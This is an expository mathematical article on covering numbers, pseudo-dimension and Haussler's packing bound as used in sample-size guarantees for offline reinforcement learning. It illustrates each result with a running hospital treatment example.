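# Covering numbers and pseudo-dimension bounds for value-function classes in offline reinforcement learning

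## What do these bounds have to prove about a fixed dataset?

Offline reinforcement learning finds a way to make a sequence of decisions using only records of past decisions, without trying anything new. For example, a hospital might want to find a better treatment rule using its records of how doctors treated patients and how the patients fared. The learner searches a family of candidate value functions, which estimate each decision's long-run benefit. The larger the family, the more likely it is that a bad candidate matches the records by luck. Covering numbers and the pseudo-dimension measure the family's size, and theorems based on them give a number of records that is enough to make such a match unlikely.

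Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as settings where learning may have to be offline. The environment in these settings includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns by trial and error, so in a clinical trial it would test its poor early policies on real patients.

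### A treatment problem

Each day a doctor measures a patient's blood pressure, heart rate, and blood lactate, then either gives a drug or withholds it. The three measurements are the state $s$, and giving or withholding the drug are the $K = 2$ possible actions $a$. The reward $r$ is 1 if the patient is stable at the next reading and 0 otherwise, and the next day's measurements are the next state $s'$.

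A Markov decision process is this arrangement plus the assumption that the distribution of $r$ and $s'$ depends only on today's state and action. Three numbers leave out much of a patient's condition, so the assumption is somewhat false in any real hospital, but the theory assumes it anyway. A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $t$ days ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible total is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and $V$ denotes this maximum.

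A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Its Q-function is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

Nobody can read this off the files directly, since it refers to an endless future under a policy that the doctors may never have followed. The Bellman operator turns it into a statement about single days. For any function $f$ of state and action, let

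$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma f(s', \pi)\,\big],$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',a')$ over the actions $a'$ that $\pi$ might take in $s'$. So $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is today's reward plus the discounted value that $f$ assigns to tomorrow. $Q^\pi$ is the only function that satisfies $f = \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ everywhere. For any other candidate, the difference $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the Bellman error. It matters because of an exact identity in Jiang and Xie's survey: if someone uses $f$ to estimate the total reward of $\pi$, the mistake equals the average Bellman error over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, divided by $1 - \gamma$.

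We can evaluate $\pi$ without a value function by weighting each recorded treatment history by the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the doctors' policy. Suppose the doctors tossed a fair coin between the two actions and $\pi$ always gives the drug. The weight on a history that matches $\pi$ doubles every day, so after a thirty-day stay it is $2^{30}$, about a billion, and only about one history in a billion matches. Estimating a Q-function avoids these weights because very different histories pass through the same states, and data on states and actions is much easier to get than data on entire histories. But this method requires someone to supply a class of candidate functions to search.

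The offline dataset is a list of $n$ transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_i')$. For example, it might contain one day from each of 10,000 patients, so $n = 10{,}000$. The doctors' habits are the behaviour policy, and together with the mix of patients they determine the distribution $\mu$ of the recorded state-action pairs. The standard analysis treats the transitions as independent draws, which Jiang and Xie acknowledge is a simplification. Consecutive days of one patient depend on each other, and a proof that uses them all has to account for that dependence.

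### One function, chosen in advance

Fix a policy $\pi$ and a candidate $f$ with values between 0 and $V$. For a single transition $z = (s,a,r,s')$ define

$$\ell_f(z) = f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s', \pi).$$

The expectation of $\ell_f$, $L(f)$, is the average Bellman error of $f$ under $\mu$. The hospital can compute the sample average $L_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_f(z_i)$, and the bounds have to limit how far it can be from $L(f)$.

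Each $\ell_f(z_i)$ lies between $-V$ and $V$, and the $n$ of them are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives

$$\Pr\big(|L_n(f) - L(f)| > t\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{n t^2}{2V^2}\Big).$$

Set the right side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_n(f) - L(f)| \le V\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

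For $V = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the right side is about 0.27. (This is less impressive than it sounds. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ turns 0.27 into 2.7 on a value scale that only runs to 10, and that is when the data visits states and actions in the same proportions as $\pi$.)

An algorithm uses the data to choose its function, so the function is not fixed in advance. Suppose it chooses from 1,000 candidates, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading sample average. On average, 50 candidates will have misleading averages, and an algorithm that minimizes $L_n$ will tend to choose those that look better than they are.

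A rich enough class contains functions that fit every record perfectly but have a large true Bellman error. Blood pressure, heart rate and lactate are real numbers, so no two patients have exactly the same readings. Define $f(s_i,a_i) = r_i$ on every recorded pair and $f = 0$ everywhere else. No recorded next state $s_i'$ equals a recorded starting state, so $f(s_i',\pi) = 0$, and $\ell_f(z_i) = r_i - r_i - 0 = 0$ for every record. But $f$ is zero at almost every state a new patient could be in, so its true average Bellman error is minus the average reward, which is $-0.6$ if patients are stable on 60% of days. The same construction works for any $n$, so adding records doesn't reduce the gap of 0.6.

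Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because this $f$ depends on the sample, so the terms $\ell_f(z_i)$ are no longer independent draws of one fixed quantity.

The hospital could lock away half the files and check the chosen function on them afterwards. The bound above is valid again for that one check, because the locked files did not influence the choice. But the check can only certify a function after it has been chosen. It does not guarantee beforehand that the search will find one worth certifying, and if the locked files are used repeatedly in the search, the original problem soon returns for those files too.

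### Every function at once

What the search needs is uniform convergence: closeness of $L_n(f)$ and $L(f)$ for all $f$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ simultaneously. Suppose every gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat f$ be the function with the smallest $|L_n|$, and let $f^*$ be any other member of the class. Then

$$|L(\hat f)| \le |L_n(\hat f)| + \varepsilon \le |L_n(f^*)| + \varepsilon \le |L(f^*)| + 2\varepsilon.$$

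It no longer matters that the algorithm chose $\hat f$ after seeing the data, because the guarantee already covered whatever it was going to choose. If $Q^\pi$ is in the class, taking $f^* = Q^\pi$ makes the last term just $2\varepsilon$. (An average can still be small because positive and negative Bellman errors cancel. The usual remedy is to weight the average in many different ways by test functions, which then need covering as well, and an algorithm that searches for a policy needs the guarantee for every policy too.)

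For a finite class the proof takes two lines. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound. Add up Hoeffding's inequality over all members of $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\Pr\big(\exists f \in \mathcal{F}: |L_n(f) - L(f)| > t\big) \le 2|\mathcal{F}|\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{nt^2}{2V^2}\Big).$$

Solving for $t$ as before, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

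$$|L_n(f) - L(f)| \le V\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(2/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

The error is of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/n}$, so it grows slowly with the size of the class. Going from one candidate to a million raises the hospital's error from 0.27 to about 0.59, and about 47,000 records would bring it back to 0.27. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) can therefore assume a finite class and still allow it to be exponentially large.

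But most classes used in practice are infinite. Suppose the candidates are linear, with an intercept and three feature weights for each of the two actions, eight real parameters in all. There are infinitely many such functions, so $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound on the error.

Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so the union bound can be applied to the functions they can represent, but the result depends on the precision. With 32 bits per weight there are at most $2^{256}$ such functions, whose logarithm is about 177, and the bound comes to 1.9. With 64 bits it comes to 2.7. This increase doesn't reflect a real difference, since the extra bits only add functions that are indistinguishable from ones already there, and the union bound counts each of them separately.

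### Counting functions up to a tolerance

The fix is to count functions as distinct only to the extent that they differ, which requires a distance between them. For a distribution $\nu$ on the inputs, the $L_p$ distance between $f$ and $g$ is $(\mathbb{E}_\nu|f-g|^p)^{1/p}$. Often $\nu$ is the empirical distribution of the sample, so the expectation is an average over the recorded points, as in the empirical $L_2$ distance used as an example in UC San Diego's *MATH 281C*, a course in mathematical statistics. Two functions that agree on every record are then at distance zero, however much they differ elsewhere.

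The covering number $N_p(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F})$ is the least number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal{F}$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The packing number $M_p(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F})$ is the largest number of members of $\mathcal{F}$ that are pairwise more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Covers are what the convergence proof wants, while packings are often easier to bound. Luckily each controls the other:

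$$M_p(2\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}) \le N_p(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}) \le M_p(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}).$$

For the right-hand inequality, take a largest packing. Every member of $\mathcal{F}$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some function in it, since otherwise adding that member would give a larger packing. So the packing is also a cover. For the left-hand inequality, two functions more than $2\varepsilon$ apart cannot both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the same centre, so they must have different centres.

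For example, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ten constants 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 9.5 cover all constant functions with values from 0 to 10. At most 10 of these functions can be more than 1 apart from each other, and at most 20 can be more than 0.5 apart, so the chain is $10 \le 10 \le 20$.

If the weight vectors of a class with $k$ real parameters lie in a ball of radius $R$, at most $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^k$ of them can be pairwise more than $\varepsilon R$ apart. Balls of radius $\varepsilon R/2$ around such vectors don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $R(1+\varepsilon/2)$, so the bound follows from comparing volumes. Its logarithm is $k\log(1+2/\varepsilon)$, which is about 24 for the eight weights and a tolerance of a tenth of the radius, and doesn't depend on the number of bits. UC San Diego's notes extend this bound from weights to functions whenever a small change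 in the weights makes a proportionally small change in the function.

### Points and thresholds

The volume argument requires a list of parameters and a bound on how much the functions change with them. The pseudo-dimension requires neither, and it generalizes the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is defined for functions that take only the values 0 and 1.

A class of 0/1 functions shatters a set of $m$ points if it realises all $2^m$ ways of labelling them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Deterministic treatment rules are 0/1 functions. The class of rules "give the drug when lactate exceeds $c$", with $c$ free to vary, has VC dimension 1 because, for two patients with different lactate levels, no choice of $c$ treats only the one with the lower level. The class "give the drug when lactate lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$" has VC dimension 2 because no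 interval can include the highest and lowest of three patients' levels and leave out the middle one.

Q-functions take real values, so the definition of pseudo-dimension gives each point a threshold. As defined in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024), a class pseudo-shatters points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ if there are thresholds $t_1,\dots,t_m$ such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class lies above $t_i$ at exactly the points $x_i$ in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class pseudo-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. For 0/1 functions, it equals the VC dimension. The thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) credits the idea to David Pollard in 1984 and the name to David Haussler in 1992.

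Here is the calculation by hand. Consider straight-line functions of lactate alone, $f(x) = b + wx$, and two patients with $x = 1$ and $x = 3$. Put the threshold at 6 for the first patient and 4 for the second. Four functions produce the four patterns:

| Function | Value at $x=1$ (threshold 6) | Value at $x=3$ (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = 8$ | 8, above | 8, above |
| $f(x) = 9 - 2x$ | 7, above | 3, below |
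| $f(x) = 5$ | 5, below | 5, above |
| $f(x) = 2$ | 2, below | 2, below |

The thresholds must stay fixed as the function changes. They can differ between points because a class may take values around 2 at one point and around 8 at another, and no single threshold would capture the variation at both.

*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) provides another small example, a class in which each function equals a fixed function inside an interval of the real line and zero outside it. The class pseudo-shatters any two points where the fixed function is nonzero. It cannot pseudo-shatter three points, because that would require intervals to pick out all eight subsets of the points, and they can pick out only seven.

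Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of all linear functions $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $d$ features. If some $d$ points have linearly independent feature lists, the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ is exactly $d$, a result that the thesis attributes to Richard Dudley.

The pseudo-dimension is at least $d$ because we can choose the weights to produce any values at the $d$ independent points. With every threshold at 0, setting each value to $+1$ or $-1$ gives any required pattern.

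The pseudo-dimension of a class of functions linear in $d$ features is at most $d$. Take any $d+1$ points. The vectors $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_{d+1}))$ lie in a subspace of dimension at most $d$, so there are numbers $v_1,\dots,v_{d+1}$, not all zero, with $\sum_i v_i f(x_i) = 0$ for every $f$ in the class. Given any thresholds $t_1,\dots,t_{d+1}$, let $c = \sum_i v_i t_i$. Flip the sign of all the $v_i$ if necessary so that $c > 0$ or, if $c = 0$, so that some $v_i$ is positive. Suppose some $f$ in the class lies above $t_i$ where $v_i > 0$ and not above it elsewhere. Then every term of $\sum_i v_i(f(x_i) - t_i)$ is at least zero, and the terms with $v_i > 0$ are strictly positive. But this sum equals $-c$, which is impossible if $c > 0$. If $c = 0$, the sum is zero but has a positive term, which is also impossible. So no function in the class produces this pattern, and the class does not pseudo-shatter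 the $d+1$ points.

The hospital's linear class therefore has pseudo-dimension 8. Clipping its functions to the range 0 to 10 doesn't raise the pseudo-dimension, because applying a fixed monotone function to every member of a class never increases it.

The other standard case is a table, which stores one free number for each pair of $S$ states and $A$ actions, so the class contains every function on the pairs. It is a linear class with one indicator feature per pair, and its pseudo-dimension is $SA$. If the hospital sorts each of its three readings into ten bins, there are 1,000 states and the pseudo-dimension is 2,000, compared with 8 for the linear class. Without the binning there are infinitely many states, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite, and the class contains the memorising function.

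The pseudo-dimension of a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$, because pseudo-shattering $m$ points takes at least $2^m$ different functions. A class of a million functions therefore has pseudo-dimension at most 19. The pseudo-dimension can be much larger than the number of parameters, since the family $\sin(\theta x)$ has one parameter and infinite pseudo-dimension. It is useful here because Haussler's theorem bounds the covering number of any bounded class in terms of its pseudo-dimension. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (Zhou, 2023) uses the pseudo-dimension to handle infinite classes, such as those that neural networks generate, whereas most earlier analyses assumed finite classes.

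### Assumptions that have nothing to do with size

Three further conditions recur in the theorems, and counting functions settles none of them.

Realizability is the assumption that the function class contains the true function. Zhou assumes that $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ in the policy class $\Pi$, while Chen and Jiang assume that the class contains the Q-function of the best policy. Enlarging the function class can only make realizability easier to satisfy.

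Bellman completeness is the assumption that applying the Bellman operator to any member of the class gives another member. The hospital's linear class would fail this assumption if tomorrow's blood pressure depended on the product of today's blood pressure and heart rate, since $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ would then contain a product that no linear function can express. Enlarging a class can break Bellman completeness, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a single function may be enough.

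Coverage is how well $\mu$ represents the states and actions that a target policy visits. A concentrability coefficient measures it as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the data contains it. If the doctors always gave the drug to patients with very low blood pressure, the coefficient is infinite for any policy that sometimes withholds it from them, and the files contain no record of what happens to those patients without it.

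## How does Haussler's bound turn pseudo-dimension into a covering number?

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 and pseudo-dimension $d$. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and under every distribution on the inputs,

$$N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}) \le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d.$$

A union bound over the cover needs only the logarithm of Haussler's bound, $1+\log(d+1)+d\log(2e/\varepsilon)$, which grows roughly linearly in $d$ and logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. The bound rests on a theorem about binary vectors from Haussler's 1991 technical report, *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube*, published in a journal in 1995. A short geometric argument extends the result to real-valued functions.

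### Counting treatment patterns

Apply a deterministic treatment rule to $n$ recorded patients and write 1 for each patient who gets the drug and 0 for each who doesn't. Every rule produces a list of length $n$. Let $V$ be the set of lists that a whole class of rules produces, and let $d$ be its VC dimension. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians found independently around 1970, limits the number of lists when $n \ge d$:

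$$|V| \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i} \le \Big(\frac{en}{d}\Big)^d.$$

UC San Diego's notes derive the second inequality with a binomial random variable, but the same calculation works without one. Let $q = d/n$. Since $q \le 1$ and $i \le d$, multiplying the $i$-th term by $q^{i-d}$ does not decrease it, so the sum is at most $q^{-d}(1+q)^n$, which is at most $(n/d)^d e^d$.

Suppose the hospital's rules give the drug when a weighted sum of the three readings exceeds a cutoff. Their VC dimension is at most 4, so on 10,000 patients they produce at most about $2\times 10^{15}$ of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible lists. But the count grows with the number of patients $n$, and two rules count as different even if they disagree about only one patient.

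Haussler counted only lists that are well separated. If any two members of $V$ differ in at least $k$ places, then

$$|V| \le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e(n+1)}{k+2d+2}\Big)^d \le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The best earlier bound was $\big((cn/k)\log(n/k)\big)^d$ for some constant $c$. Haussler's improvement removes the logarithm.

The rules "give the drug when lactate exceeds $c$" have $d=1$. On 100 patients with different lactate levels, they produce 101 lists of decisions. Keeping every tenth list gives 11 that differ pairwise in at least 10 places, which is the largest number possible. The theorem's bound is 213, about twenty times too large. But if the lists must differ in at least 10% of places, the bound is at most 296 for any number of patients.

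### Lists that differ in one place

The proof uses a graph whose vertices are the lists in $V$, with an edge between two lists if they differ in exactly one place. The first step is to show that this graph has at most $d$ times as many edges as lists, so $|E| \le d|V|$. Nati Linial suggested to Haussler a way to prove this by moving lists around.

For a patient $i$, the shift changes the 1 at place $i$ to a 0 in each list that has one, unless the resulting list is already in $V$. The shift keeps the number of lists the same and doesn't reduce the number of edges. If both ends of an edge move, or neither does, the edge survives. If only one end $v$ moves, the other end $u$ must also have a 1 at place $i$, and it didn't move because its copy with a 0 there was already in $V$. After the shift, $v$ is next to that copy, and the edge between them replaces the lost one.

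Shifting also creates no newly shattered sets. Suppose the shifted lists shatter a set of patients that includes $i$. Any list that still has a 1 at place $i$ was not changed by the shift, so $V$ already contained both that list and its copy with a 0. The original lists therefore shattered the same set.

We repeat this for every patient until no list changes, and call the result $W$. If a list is in $W$, so is every list obtained by turning some of its ones into zeros. So for each list in $W$, $W$ shatters the set of patients marked 1 in that list. Since the VC dimension of $W$ is at most $d$, no list in it has more than $d$ ones. Counting the lists with at most $d$ ones proves Sauer's lemma. Each edge of $W$ joins a list to another with one fewer 1, and each list has at most $d$ such neighbours, so $W$ has at most $d|W|$ edges. The original graph had as many lists and no more edges, so the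 same bound holds for it.

The graph on the 101 cutoff lists is a path with 100 edges. Shifting turns it into a star, also with 100 edges, whose centre is the all-zeros list and whose leaves are the 100 lists with a single 1.

### Predicting one patient from the others

Draw a list from $V$ at random, with any probabilities $P$, and reveal every entry except patient $i$'s. If only one list in $V$ fits, the hidden entry is certain. If two lists $u$ and $v$ fit, they form an edge, and the hidden entry has variance $P(u)P(v)/(P(u)+P(v))^2$. This situation arises with probability $P(u)+P(v)$, so the edge contributes

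$$\frac{P(u)P(v)}{P(u)+P(v)} \le \min\big(P(u),P(v)\big)$$

to the expected variance.

Now assign every edge to one of its two ends so that no list owns more than $d$ edges. Hall's marriage theorem guarantees such an assignment as long as any set of edges that touches $w$ lists has at most $dw$ members. The sparsity result supplies this condition, because every subset of $V$ also has VC dimension at most $d$. Charging each edge to its owner gives

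$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{entry } i \mid \text{all other entries})\big] \le \sum_{v\in V} d\,P(v) = d.$$

(Haussler's report proves $2d$ by a simpler assignment and takes the sharper $d$ from a weighting argument in earlier work with Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth.)

The same inequality holds for any $m$ patients picked at random from the $n$, so their $m$ variances sum to at most $d$. Because the picks are interchangeable, the variances all have the same expectation, which is therefore at most $d/m$. So if the hospital watches an unknown rule treat $m-1$ random patients, the remaining variance in the rule's treatment of the next patient is at most $d/m$ on average.

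Separation pushes the other way. Give every list in $V$ equal probability, reveal the entries of $m-1$ random patients, and group the lists that agree on all of them. Let $M$ be the number of groups. Two independent draws from a group of $N_j$ lists are different lists with probability $1-1/N_j$, and different lists disagree on at least $k$ of the $n-m+1$ patients not yet revealed. The variance of a 0/1 quantity is half the probability that two independent draws of it differ. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the lists, and comparing with $d/m$ gives

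$$\frac{k}{2(n-m+1)}\Big(1-\frac{M}{|V|}\Big) \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

Haussler sets $m$ to $(2d+2)(n+1)/(k+2d+2)$, rounded up. With this choice the inequality becomes $1-M/|V| \le d/(d+1)$, so $|V| \le (d+1)M$. Sauer's lemma on $m-1$ patients gives

$$M \le \Big(\frac{e(m-1)}{d}\Big)^d \le \Big(1+\frac1d\Big)^d\Big(\frac{2e(n+1)}{k+2d+2}\Big)^d,$$

and $(1+1/d)^d$ is less than $e$. That completes the proof, apart from $k=1$ and $k=2$, where Sauer's lemma on all $n$ patients is already enough.

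### Where the old logarithm came from

An older argument also samples patients and applies Sauer's lemma, but it requires the sample to distinguish every pair of lists. Suppose there are $N$ lists and each pair differs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the patients. A random sample of size $m$ misses all the differences between a given pair with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so $m$ has to be about $2\log N/\varepsilon$. Sauer's lemma then gives $N \le (2e\log N/(\varepsilon d))^d$. Since $\log N$ is about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, this leaves an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ inside the bracket.

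Haussler's sample is smaller and leaves some lists indistinguishable. Under the inequality $|V| \le (d+1)M$, an average of up to $d+1$ lists can share each pattern on the sample, which adds only a leading factor of $d+1$ to the bound.

Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, quote Jiří Matoušek's remark that Haussler's argument "looks like a magician's trick" and give a shorter proof based on a learning algorithm, which again uses the edge assignment. Given $n$ patients with known treatments and one new patient, the algorithm lists the patterns on all $n+1$ patients that fit the known treatments. If two patterns fit, it follows the one that does *not* own the edge between them. The true pattern owns at most $d$ edges, so the algorithm errs for at most $d$ of the $n+1$ possible choices of new patient, and its expected error is at most $d/(n+1)$.

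Now take a class whose members disagree pairwise with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and train the algorithm on $n = 2d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ examples. By Markov's inequality its output is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. No output can be that close to two members at once, and members that agree on the sample lead to the same output. So on average at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the class consists of members with different patterns on the sample, and

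$$(1-\delta)\,|\mathcal{F}| \le \Big(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon\delta}\Big)^d.$$

Setting $\delta = d/(d+1)$ recovers Haussler's constants exactly. Any deterministic learner with an error guarantee can replace the algorithm. Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy show that using a learner that picks some rule consistent with its data, together with the classical guarantee for such learners, gives the older bound, including its logarithmic factor.

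### How much of the bound is real

Haussler also built a family that nearly reaches the bound. Suppose there are $d$ wards with $s$ patients each, so $n = sd$, and each ward has its own lactate cutoff. The VC dimension is $d$, because a single cutoff cannot shatter two patients in the same ward. There are $(s+1)^d$ lists, more than $(n/d)^d$.

Fix one list and count those that differ from it in at most $k$ places. Such a list spreads at most $k$ disagreements over $d$ wards, and in each ward the cutoff moves either up or down, so there are at most $2^d\binom{k+d}{d} \le (2e(k+d)/d)^d$ of them. Choose any list, throw away everything within $k$ places of it, choose another from what remains, and continue. This procedure lasts for at least

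$$\Big(\frac{n}{2e(k+d)}\Big)^d$$

steps, and the chosen lists are more than $k$ places apart.

So no general bound can have a smaller exponent than $d$. The constant inside the bracket is much less certain, and Haussler's report left its best value as an open problem. When $k$ is large compared with $d$, the upper bound has $2e$ where the lower bound has $1/(2e)$, a ratio of about 30 for every unit of dimension. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the logarithm of the largest possible packing lies somewhere between about 6 and 43. Sample sizes derived from the upper bound could therefore be several times larger than necessary for this reason alone.

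### From zeros and ones to value functions

The theorem treats a list of $n$ patients as equally important, but the version without $n$ carries over to any distribution $\nu$. Take finitely many 0/1 functions that disagree pairwise with probability more than $\varepsilon$ under $\nu$, and draw a very long list of inputs from $\nu$. By the law of large numbers, some such list has every pair disagreeing on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. The bound $e(d+1)(2e/\varepsilon)^d$ applies to that list and doesn't depend on its length. (Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy's proof covers general distributions directly.)

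For a function $f$ with values between 0 and 1, consider pairs $(x,t)$ in which $x$ comes from $\nu$ and $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The subgraph of $f$ is the set of pairs with $t < f(x)$, that is, the region under its graph. Two functions $f$ and $g$ disagree about a pair when $t$ falls between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, which has probability $|f(x)-g(x)|$. Averaging over $x$,

$$\Pr\big((x,t)\text{ lies in exactly one subgraph}\big) = \mathbb{E}_\nu|f-g|.$$

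The $L_1$ distance between two functions is therefore the probability that their subgraphs disagree.

For example, two lines from the earlier pseudo-shattering calculation, $f(x)=8$ and $g(x)=9-2x$, take the values 8 and 7 at the first patient and 8 and 3 at the second, so their average distance is 3. If $t$ is uniform between 0 and 10, it lands between the two values with probability 0.1 for the first patient and 0.5 for the second. The average probability is 0.3, which is the average distance divided by the range of 10.

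The VC dimension of the subgraphs is the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, because shattering the pairs $(x_1,t_1),\dots,(x_m,t_m)$ means that $\mathcal{F}$ pseudo-shatters $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with those thresholds. The points $x_i$ in a shattered set must be distinct, since any function above the higher of two thresholds at the same $x$ is also above the lower one. Haussler's theorem for subgraphs therefore bounds the packing number of $\mathcal{F}$ in terms of its pseudo-dimension. A largest packing is also a cover, which proves the bound at the start of this section. Philip Long and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi had worked out the extension to the pseudo-dimension by the time Haussler revised the report in 1992.

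*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), a paper on offline reinforcement learning with constraints on the policy, defines the pseudo-dimension in the same way, as the VC dimension of the functions $\mathrm{sign}(f(x)-y)$. Its printed definition of an $L_1$ cover, presumably by mistake, puts the absolute value outside the average, so two functions count as close whenever their sample averages are close. Under that definition, ten functions would cover any class with values between 0 and 1 at tolerance 0.05, even a class that can memorise the data, so a small cover would not imply uniform convergence.

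### The $L_2$ version and the numbers

Some concentration arguments need an $L_2$ cover. When two functions have values between 0 and 1, $|f-g|$ is at most 1, so squaring can only shrink it:

$$\|f-g\|_2^2 \le \|f-g\|_1.$$

An $L_1$ cover at tolerance $\varepsilon^2$ is therefore an $L_2$ cover at tolerance $\varepsilon$, provided its centres also have values between 0 and 1. They do, since the members of a largest packing belong to the class. Dividing every function by $B$ extends both bounds to functions with values between 0 and $B$:

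$$N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}) \le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2eB}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d, \qquad N_2(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}) \le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2eB^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)^d.$$

Haussler's bound depends on the range of the functions only through its width. Subtracting one fixed function from every member of a class changes neither the distances between members nor the pseudo-dimension. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) uses this invariance to bound the error of a fitted value function in a control problem.

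The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ has doubled from $d$ to $2d$. This is unavoidable for general classes, because 0/1 functions satisfy the inequality with equality, and the ward construction then gives $L_2$ packings of size about $(1/(2e\varepsilon^2))^d$. The exponent stays at $d$ for linear functions with values between 0 and $B$. They lie in a ball of radius $B$ in a $d$-dimensional space, so the volume argument gives at most $(1+2B/\varepsilon)^d$.

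For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $B=1$, the factor $e(d+1)$ is about 29.9, with logarithm 3.4. In $L_1$ the bracket is $2e/0.1 \approx 54.4$, whose logarithm is 3.996, so

$$\log N_1 \le 3.4 + 10\times 3.996 \approx 43.4.$$

In $L_2$ the bracket is ten times larger, which adds $10\log 10 \approx 23.0$ and gives $\log N_2 \le 66.4$. *CMPUT 654 Fa 23* (2023), a set of lecture notes on learning theory, omits the factor $d$ in front of the logarithm in the $L_1$ bound, which with these numbers would give 7.4 instead of 43.4.

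Other published versions of the bound are larger. Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy derive $2(4e/\varepsilon)^d$ from Chazelle's simplification of Haussler's proof. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Covering numbers of the VC subgraph classes* uses the older argument with random thresholds and reaches $\big((8e/\varepsilon)\log(7/\varepsilon)\big)^d$ for functions between $-1$ and 1. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) uses the common textbook form for $L_2$, $KV(16e)^V(B/\varepsilon)^{2V}$, where $K$ is an unspecified constant and $V$ is the VC index. The index can exceed the pseudo-dimension by one, so the bound for a class with pseudo-dimension 10 has to use $V=11$.

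| Distance | Bound on the covering number | Logarithm for $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Haussler's constants | 43.4 |
| $L_1$ | Chazelle's version | 47.6 |
| $L_1$ | Older argument, with the extra logarithm | 59.6 |
| $L_2$ | Haussler's constants | 66.4 |
| $L_2$ | Textbook form with $V=11$ | 94.6 plus $\log K$ |

The hospital's linear class, clipped to the range 0 to 10, has $d=8$ and $B=10$. At a tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm of its covering number is at most 40.7 in $L_1$ and 64.7 in $L_2$. Both bounds are well below the 177 that came from counting 32-bit weights. For the table with 1,000 states and two actions, the $L_1$ bound is about 9,400, close to the number of records, so that class is still far too large for 10,000 patients.

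### Why the bound must hold for every distribution

The hospital doesn't know $\mu$, and nobody chose it to suit the analysis. If a bound assumed that $\mu$ had a smooth density, for example, the hospital couldn't check that assumption. Haussler's bound requires only the pseudo-dimension, which is a property of the function class alone.

The convergence proof also measures distances on the recorded sample, which is random. Because the covering bound holds for every distribution, it holds for the empirical distribution of whatever sample the hospital has. The Bellman error evaluates $f$ at both the recorded states and the next states. These two sets have different distributions, but the same covering bound applies to both.

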